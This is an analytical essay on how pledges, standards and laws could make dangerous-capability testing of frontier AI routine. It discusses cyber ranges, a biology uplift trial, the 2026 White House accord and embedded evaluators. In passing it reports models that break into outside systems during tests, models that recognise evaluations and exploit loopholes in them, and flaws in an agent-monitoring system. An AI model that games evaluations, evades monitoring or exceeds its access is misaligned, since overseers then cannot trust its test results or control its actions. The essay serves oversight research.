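# How regulation, voluntary commitments and industry standards can make dangerous-capability evaluations routine for frontier AI

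## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and what would make it routine

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual concerns are cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that act outside their developer's control. The tests matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Abilities emerge during training, and frontier developers, the companies that train these models, do not deliberately build in each one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, and that testing sometimes fails to reveal this.

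Evaluations already influence what companies release. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework that year, which is a written policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when they find one. Most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of them by law.

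Testing becomes routine when every model that might be dangerous is tested at a known point and to a known standard, whether or not this is convenient for the developer. Three routes could lead there. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes without being legally required to. A technical standard is a written specification, agreed by a standards body or an industry group, of how to do something. A mandate is a legal duty backed by a penalty or by a power to stop a release. These routes overlap in practice, since a law can refer to a standard and a standard can begin as one company's habit.

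### From a threat to a decision

Evaluators first describe a threat by writing down who might do harm, what help those people would want from a model and how the harm would come about. The threat might be criminals who already have access to part of a company's network and want to reach its customer database.

Evaluators cannot test for a harm by causing it, so they build proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the dangerous one. For example, a model might be tested on a simulated network instead of a real company's, or on growing a harmless virus instead of a lethal one. Barnett and Thiergart explain that this works only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. If a model can cause the harm without the skill being tested, it can fail the proxy and still be dangerous.

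The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, further training or more attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a test can understate a model's ability by limiting how long it can work. The researchers are mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models by agreement with developers. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common score, and varied the token budget, the usual measure of how long a model can work. A token is a word or a piece of one. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual published budget. They let models summarise their earlier work when they ran out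 of room and submit answers repeatedly. Scores in cybersecurity and mathematics, among other fields, kept rising well past the usual budgets, and newer models solved harder tasks at large budgets that they would not have solved at small ones. A test with a fixed budget can therefore understate the ability of each new generation by more than the last. Even the scores in this study are lower bounds, because the researchers deliberately kept their elicitation techniques simple.

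More elicitation adds to computing costs and can also make results harder to compare over time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a suite of cyber tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. The cap keeps results comparable from one year to the next, but the institute acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. A regulator would like both a measure of progress and an estimate of the worst case, and one test run can seldom provide both.

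Evaluators score the attempts, for example by the share that succeed or the number of steps completed, though they still disagree over scoring rules. They compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. The release goes ahead if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise, the developer may add safeguards, restrict access to vetted users, hold the model back or stop training until it has dealt with the risk.

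Developers also use the procedure to anticipate dangerous abilities. They test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear first, and treat them as a warning. This helps only if somebody notices the precursor before the dangerous ability appears, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no method that predicts how long the gap between the two will be, or whether there will be one.

### Automated tasks, red teams and trials with people

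Automated tasks are the easiest kind of test to repeat, because a computer checks the answers and the evaluator can run the same set on every new model. But they become less informative as models improve. According to METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts on a set of virology troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. A developer could use such a benchmark to help rule out the risk while models scored below experts, but a score above theirs does not show whether a beginner with the model could carry out any of the work in a laboratory.

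In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and search for ways to misuse the model. They can follow up whatever looks promising, which a fixed set of tasks doesn't allow. But Bengio and colleagues report that the findings vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use, and that researchers doubt whether the results are reproducible. Red-teaming is therefore useful for discovering dangers, but its results are an awkward basis for a legal pass mark.

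An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare how far they get. Of the three kinds of test, it comes closest to answering the question policymakers ask about biological weapons, but it is by far the slowest.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI's network test, "The Last Ones", is one of the more ambitious automated tasks. AISI designed the simulated corporate network, which has four subnets and about 20 machines. The model starts without login credentials. According to the news site The Decoder, the model has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

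Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts give an observed success rate of 30%, but the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 11% to 60%. This range is the 95% Wilson interval, a common way to express the uncertainty from a small sample. With p = 0.3, n = 10 and z = 1.96, its centre is (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n), or about 0.36, and it extends about 0.25 to either side.

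That is a serious problem for a pass/fail rule. Suppose a regulator blocked any model that finished the range in at least half of ten attempts. Mythos Preview would pass, though a true rate of 50% is well within its interval. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would finish four or fewer times, and so pass, in about 38% of such tests. A hundred attempts with thirty successes would narrow the interval to roughly 22% to 40%, at ten times the cost. A rule should also fix the number of attempts in advance, or at least the conditions for stopping. Otherwise, a tester with an interest in the outcome can stop when the results happen to favor them. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues a test when uncertainty is high and ends it when the estimate is precise or stable enough.

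A rule could instead count a single full success as crossing the threshold. This suits severe harms better, because an attacker can often try again, and it gives a clear result for Mythos Preview. Luck still matters for models that rarely succeed. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average has about a 35% chance of failing ten in a row.

By May, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, though The Decoder had earlier reported 2 of 10. None of these differences is large for samples of ten, and the uncertainty intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap widely. Results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, are more informative. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but AISI cautioned that the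 failure was weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Within weeks, the newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so it would have been a mistake to treat the April failure as evidence of safety.

The April result is also limited because neither range had active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It shows that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has provided access. There is more recent evidence on stronger targets, but it concerns a different model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited high-impact vulnerabilities, though the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The paper judged that offensive use of the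 model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best public example of an uplift trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that could use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

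The primary endpoint was completion of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Together, these tasks model the core of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of those without (6.6%).

The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions. METR, which had a researcher among the trial's senior authors, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems a reasonable response to evidence about the models of mid-2025, but the result is much weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. So few people finished in either group that the ratio between the two success rates has a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a model that cuts a novice's chances by three quarters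 to one that more than doubles them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Some of the more detailed measurements suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It put the benefit at about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

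These results don't show that later models are safe. GPT-5 arrived about six weeks into the eight-week trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last week, so most of the work relied on older systems. Users also get better at working with models. In the trial, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and people with more practice, or with software built for laboratory work, might get much further. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

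Repeating the trial for every release is hardly practical. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers typically allow days or a few weeks between the end of training and release. METR proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick tests used in between are still informative. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which isn't possible for a model that anyone can download and keep.

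A larger effect in a future trial would matter a good deal. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the wet-lab study with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

Completing a dangerous task shows that a model is capable of it, but a failure can have causes other than inability. The token budget may have been too small, or an irrelevant obstacle may have stopped the model, as in the first attempt at Cooling Tower. The evaluators may have overlooked a threat altogether. The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and more prone to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could allow dangerous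 capabilities to go undetected before release.

How much this matters depends on the threat. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to compensate by giving themselves an advantage over any attacker. They can test a version without safety training and train it further on the task, while the public gets only monitored access. If evaluators still can't get the model to do the task, an ordinary criminal probably can't either. This comparison doesn't apply to a model that might act on its own. Evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its ability, and it is unclear how they could establish that they had.

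Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish the assumptions behind a safety claim, justify them and submit them to outside experts. Development would have to stop if the justification was inadequate. The disclosure and review steps would be useful under almost any regime. The requirement to stop is far more drastic than it looks, because they also hold that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions well. Taken literally, it would halt much of frontier development now. People who think the danger is close will see that as an advantage, while others will want a rule that lets a developer proceed under uncertainty, with safeguards in place and a duty to test again.

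### What any scheme has to settle

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the case for combining the routes before most of the tests described above existed. Their paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, had 24 authors from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It argued that regulation of frontier models needs at least three things: a process for setting safety standards, a way for regulators to see what developers are doing, and a mechanism to ensure compliance. Each depends on the others. A standard protects nobody if developers ignore it, and a regulator cannot punish a breach it doesn't know about or enforce "adequate testing" until someone has defined the term.

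They regarded self-regulation as an important start that would probably not be enough. They also considered fines from a supervisory authority and, for the highest-risk activities, requiring a licence to release a model or even to train one. They took seriously the objections that rules introduced too early can lock in immature methods, that compliance costs can entrench the largest companies, and that a regulator without its own experts may come to depend on the firms it oversees. The first objection is still as strong because the tests are changing so fast.

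A scheme that looks strict can fail because of a single gap. For example, a heavy fine for skipping a test achieves little if the developer is allowed to run the test with a tiny token budget. Asking five questions exposes such gaps, whether the scheme is a voluntary commitment, a standard or a law.

1. Coverage: which developers and models fall under the scheme? Laws often draw the line by training compute, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 FLOP as a possible starting point, and noted that better data and algorithms can produce the same ability with less.
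2. Timing: when does the test happen? A test before public release may come too late if the company has already used the model internally for months, or if somebody has stolen it. A test of an early checkpoint may miss what the final version can do.
3. Quality: how good must the test be? This includes the choice of tasks, the effort put into elicitation and the number of attempts.
4. Independence: who checks? The developer may mark its own work, or a third-party evaluator or a government body may run the tests. An auditor may instead check whether the developer's practices and claims meet a stated rule. In each case much depends on how much access the outsiders get.
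5. Consequence: what follows from a bad result, and what follows from a skipped test? A scheme can punish a company for failing to test and still leave it free to release a model that crossed the threshold.

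## Pledges to governments: the White House in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and the White House accord of 2026

Leading AI companies have promised governments three times that they would check their models for dangerous capabilities: at the White House in July 2023, around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. None of these pledges is legally binding, though California and New York have since passed laws requiring a published safety framework, which was one of the promises made in Seoul. A voluntary promise can still change what companies do, but only if it is precise enough for people to recognise a breach and someone is checking for breaches.

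### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the text. In the first of eight commitments, the companies promised red-teaming by their own staff and by independent experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope". They promised to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to publish reports on their models, including the safety evaluations they had conducted.

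The list of dangers still holds up, but the scope had a gap. The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any on the market, so it did not apply to a developer whose new model only matched GPT-4. The September version instead compared a new model with the same company's previous best, which closed the gap, at least for the companies that signed then. The companies did not say in either version how much red-teaming was enough, and their red-teaming promise applied only to public releases, not internal use. The White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance.

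Wang and colleagues tried to do the missing check from outside. They drew 30 yes-or-no indicators from the text of the commitments and scored the 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately judged all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Weight security matters for testing because a thief who copies the weights can remove any safeguards the developer added after a worrying test result. The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes from one company, Palantir, which has a zero in the text and full marks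 in the table of scores. Either average is the lowest among the eight commitments.

Companies scored an average of 35% on red-teaming, the commitment closest to dangerous-capability evaluation. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of internal red-teaming at seven companies and of external red-teaming at eight. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had covered all the listed risks, and six companies had published no evidence of either kind. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attributed to market forces, but only five reported safety evaluations.

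A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that the company broke its promise. The companies had not promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a detailed account of how a company protects its weights could help a thief. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so parts of the text did not fit them well. But the method can also overstate a company's compliance. A yes-or-no indicator gives the same credit for a token red-teaming exercise as for a thorough one, and the researchers awarded points for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct undermined them. The 53% figure could therefore be too low or too high.

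The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything. The July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, but Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices just fitted the commitments better. Outside testing did not immediately expand. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, when there was no pledge. According to the AI Lab Watch blog post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, METR seemed to have had no special access since. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that let a US government institute test their models, but Wang and colleagues found no equivalent at the other 14 companies.

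### Seoul and the promise to publish a framework

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments went further. The companies promised to assess severe risks before deploying a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Neither White House text contains this last promise. However, each company would choose its own thresholds and explain them in a safety framework that it would publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

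Sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledge. Alongside the large American developers, they included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. This makes it the only one of these pledges with much reach outside North America.

At least half of the 16 Seoul signatories met the deadline. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit, lists new or updated frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. Anthropic already had one, which brings the count to eight. The *International AI Safety Report*'s figure of twelve companies for 2025 can't update this count because it isn't limited to the Seoul signatories.

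It is much harder to establish whether a company followed its framework than whether it published one, as a dispute over OpenAI's o1 model showed. Critics objected that OpenAI had not run certain safety evaluations on the final version. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, replied in a CNBC interview, which NBC Los Angeles carried in May 2025 as *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and ‘illicit advice'*. He said that OpenAI had tested near-final versions and that new tests were not needed because the later changes were too minor to cause a significant jump in the model's intelligence or reasoning. He conceded that the company had missed an opportunity to explain the difference more clearly.

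Heidecke may well be right about o1, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word that the changes were minor. Two versions of a model can perform differently, as two versions of Claude Mythos Preview did on the Cooling Tower range, though those may have differed more from each other than OpenAI's did. The companies that made the Seoul commitments never agreed on how much a model may change before it needs another test.

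They also had nobody to settle such a question. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which outsiders can observe what an organisation does, a competent body can make it justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. In the o1 case, outsiders learned roughly what OpenAI had done, but a journalist rather than a competent body obtained the justification, and nobody could have imposed a consequence beyond bad publicity. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and regards the companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest in institutional design, but includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

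### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier pledges, did not sign, and neither did any company from outside the United States. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page accord, which sets out four layers of control.

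1. Internal controls: the company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team: its members check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
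3. An external auditor or evaluator: an independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. A board committee: independent directors oversee the arrangement, receive reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

This structure is more developed than anything in the 2023 commitments. It includes an outside check and makes named people inside the company responsible for acting on the findings. It also covers training, so a company could in principle detect a danger well before release.

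The accord's requirements for testing itself are much weaker. A company has to "monitor" capabilities, but it doesn't have to run any particular evaluation before release, and the accord has no equivalent of the 2023 promise to bring in independent experts for every major model. The external auditor examines the company's controls, so it could truthfully report that monitoring works as designed even if the company had never tested whether its model could help a novice produce a virus.

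Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also establishes no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, objects that the companies can define safety on their own terms.

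The accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. The board committee comes closest, because it is supposed to ensure that the company fixes any problems, but the text does not give it authority over a launch. Companies can choose to hold back a model without an accord, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week.

A company that skips a test faces no penalty under the accord, which also does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official compares it with the agreements that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States negotiates with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable and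 enforceable. The former official argues that a government lawyer would strike out the accord's central phrase, that the signatories "believe each company should" implement the four layers, because nobody can prove such a statement false. The firm word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet. This criticism is fair but slightly overstated, since the signatories also write near the end that they are "committed to doing this".

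A false public claim can have legal consequences even when the promise behind it is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, is investigating several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that announced an audit and never commissioned one might be vulnerable to legal action, but it would be much harder to show that a company had lied about having "robust" controls.

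The dates set in December make the accord easier to check. Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. The White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing the controls by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

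Outsiders can check whether a company has an auditor on 1 January, which makes this pledge an improvement on those worded with "should". But the auditors will be in place up to a month before the minimum standards they might use to judge the controls. The White House also describes their job as monitoring "model safety", which is broader than checking that controls work. An auditor with the broader job would have to test the models, or at least examine the company's tests closely, while one who only checked controls could do so without testing the models.

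### Evaluators inside the companies

A more specific promise came on 12 September, 17 days before the accord, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of development. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the first step of his plan as embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed and also committed to embedded evaluators.

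Anthropic fulfilled its pledge within five weeks, announcing on 15 October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, this access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as exceptions.

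METR may publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. An evaluator that has to stay silent about redactions can end up with its name on a report that omits the worst finding.

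METR is alone in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less access but can still publish without permission. In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish, Infobae reports. SecureBio therefore has less freedom than METR to report its findings, although it works on one of the gravest misuse risks. There are good reasons to keep recipes for pathogens out of a public report, but a right to redact them would be enough, while a right of approval also gives Anthropic control over whether the conclusions are published.

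Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Like the examiners, METR's team can notice things a company would not think to report. But bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic.

It is too early to judge the results. METR (2026) lists reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. These reviews are hard to credit to the new arrangement, because METR had already reviewed several such reports before it received the wider access, and the first of the two came only five days after the announcement.

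OpenAI had tried something similar before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They received internal code, documentation and access to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched them, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

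The terms improved on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, that Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations, and that Goodfire will analyse models during training. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

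Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

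In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Altman had committed to matching Anthropic's employee-level access, but OpenAI grants access "based on what each evaluation needs". OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the accord, which asked for less than Altman promised. Thezvi's reading seems right, though OpenAI calls the programme a first phase and could still grant the promised access.

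OpenAI and Anthropic have opened themselves to outside scrutiny mainly on one kind of danger. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and METR's published reviews of Anthropic's August report cover misalignment and automated research. This work is useful because the summer's break-ins happened during tests, before any public release, but it adds little evidence about whether a model would help a novice build a weapon. Even if an embedded evaluator found such an ability, they could only report it, and the company would still decide whether to release the model.

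### A step towards law, or a substitute for it

Wildeford makes the best case for pledges as preparation for law. Good rules are hard to write in advance for a technology that few people understand. A voluntary period lets companies find out what works, and governments can then write it into law. In aviation, airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before regulators made many of them compulsory. Pledges may gain legal force even without a new statute, since courts deciding whether a company was negligent often consider what its competitors normally do.

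The Seoul commitments offer some support for this, since they asked companies to publish safety frameworks and California and New York have since passed laws that require them. Developers also present their promises as groundwork for law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI: A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, includes the 2023 commitments among the existing "building blocks" for national rules. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that the company wants federal law to codify recent and pending state laws. The accord's signatories write that it may make sense over time to turn their steps into law or regulation.

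The opposite argument is that a pledge gives politicians a reason not to legislate. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry quoted in Nautilus, summarised the accord as "We agree not to be regulated". The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Three years later, the White House has secured another voluntary text, which is less specific about what to test. If pledges were steadily turning into law, the testing provisions should have become more precise. According to Baker Botts, the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation in favour of what Trump calls "self-policing".

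Still, it is hard to show that the pledges caused this. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and he would probably have opposed a federal testing law even without an accord to point to. The accord has not stopped other lawmakers, either. Illinois now requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that several bills and drafts, some bipartisan, are circulating in Congress. The leading proposals include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but lawmakers have not agreed on what a final bill should include. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that she is more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago. She credits public engagement and the states' new laws, and does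 not mention the companies' promises.

It is unproven that pledges replace law, but the case that they lead to law is also weaker than the aviation story suggests. Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules, as Wildeford acknowledges, and its accidents were local. AI developers may not have that long, and he concludes that voluntary commitments will probably have to become binding.

In the meantime, pledges help lawmakers most when they include specific terms that a law can copy. Lawmakers can require companies to publish a framework, or write into law a right like METR's to comment on redactions. A promise of "robust" controls is too vague to help them much. By February 2027, Congress may be able to compare six companies' internal standards and contracts with auditors, if the companies are willing to share them.

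## Companies' own safety frameworks and the pressure of competition

A developer writes a safety framework to decide in advance what it will do if a test finds a dangerous capability. Companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish these frameworks, but each company writes and interprets its own and can change it. A developer can loosen its rules just when following them would hurt its business, which is likely to be when a rival is close behind.

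METR compared 12 published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, and 11 describe how the company will protect its model weights. Commitments about testing are less common. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when or how often the company will run evaluations, and only seven commit the company to drawing out a model's full ability during evaluations. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

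METR recorded whether each framework contained an element, not how demanding the element was, so a vague promise to halt counts as much as a precise one. The counts also date from December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its framework.

### From a test score to a decision

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all compare test results with capability thresholds, but they don't look for the same dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version METR examined, also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework and treats nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for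 further research.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned models with access to sensitive systems, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattacks, even though Mythos Preview succeeded on UK AISI's simulated network.

OpenAI defines two capability levels for each danger. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way.

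All three companies consider how much a model helps with biological weapons, but they use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023. OpenAI looks for "meaningful" help to novices and Anthropic for a model that can "significantly" help them, but neither word specifies how many more novices would have to succeed. The 2025 wet-lab trial was too imprecise to show whether the help met either company's standard.

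Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 shows how much this leaves to judgement. Teams of experts used the model on two research scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

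Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Thezvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. This is a fair complaint, because if each model does slightly better than the last and the company has never named a score, no single result will seem like enough reason to act.

The companies also differ on when they must report on or review a model. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and its riskier internal ones, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed. The model could therefore do sensitive work, on its own or with employees, for weeks before outsiders learn of the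 danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stricter sequence, in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to internal use, and another before release.

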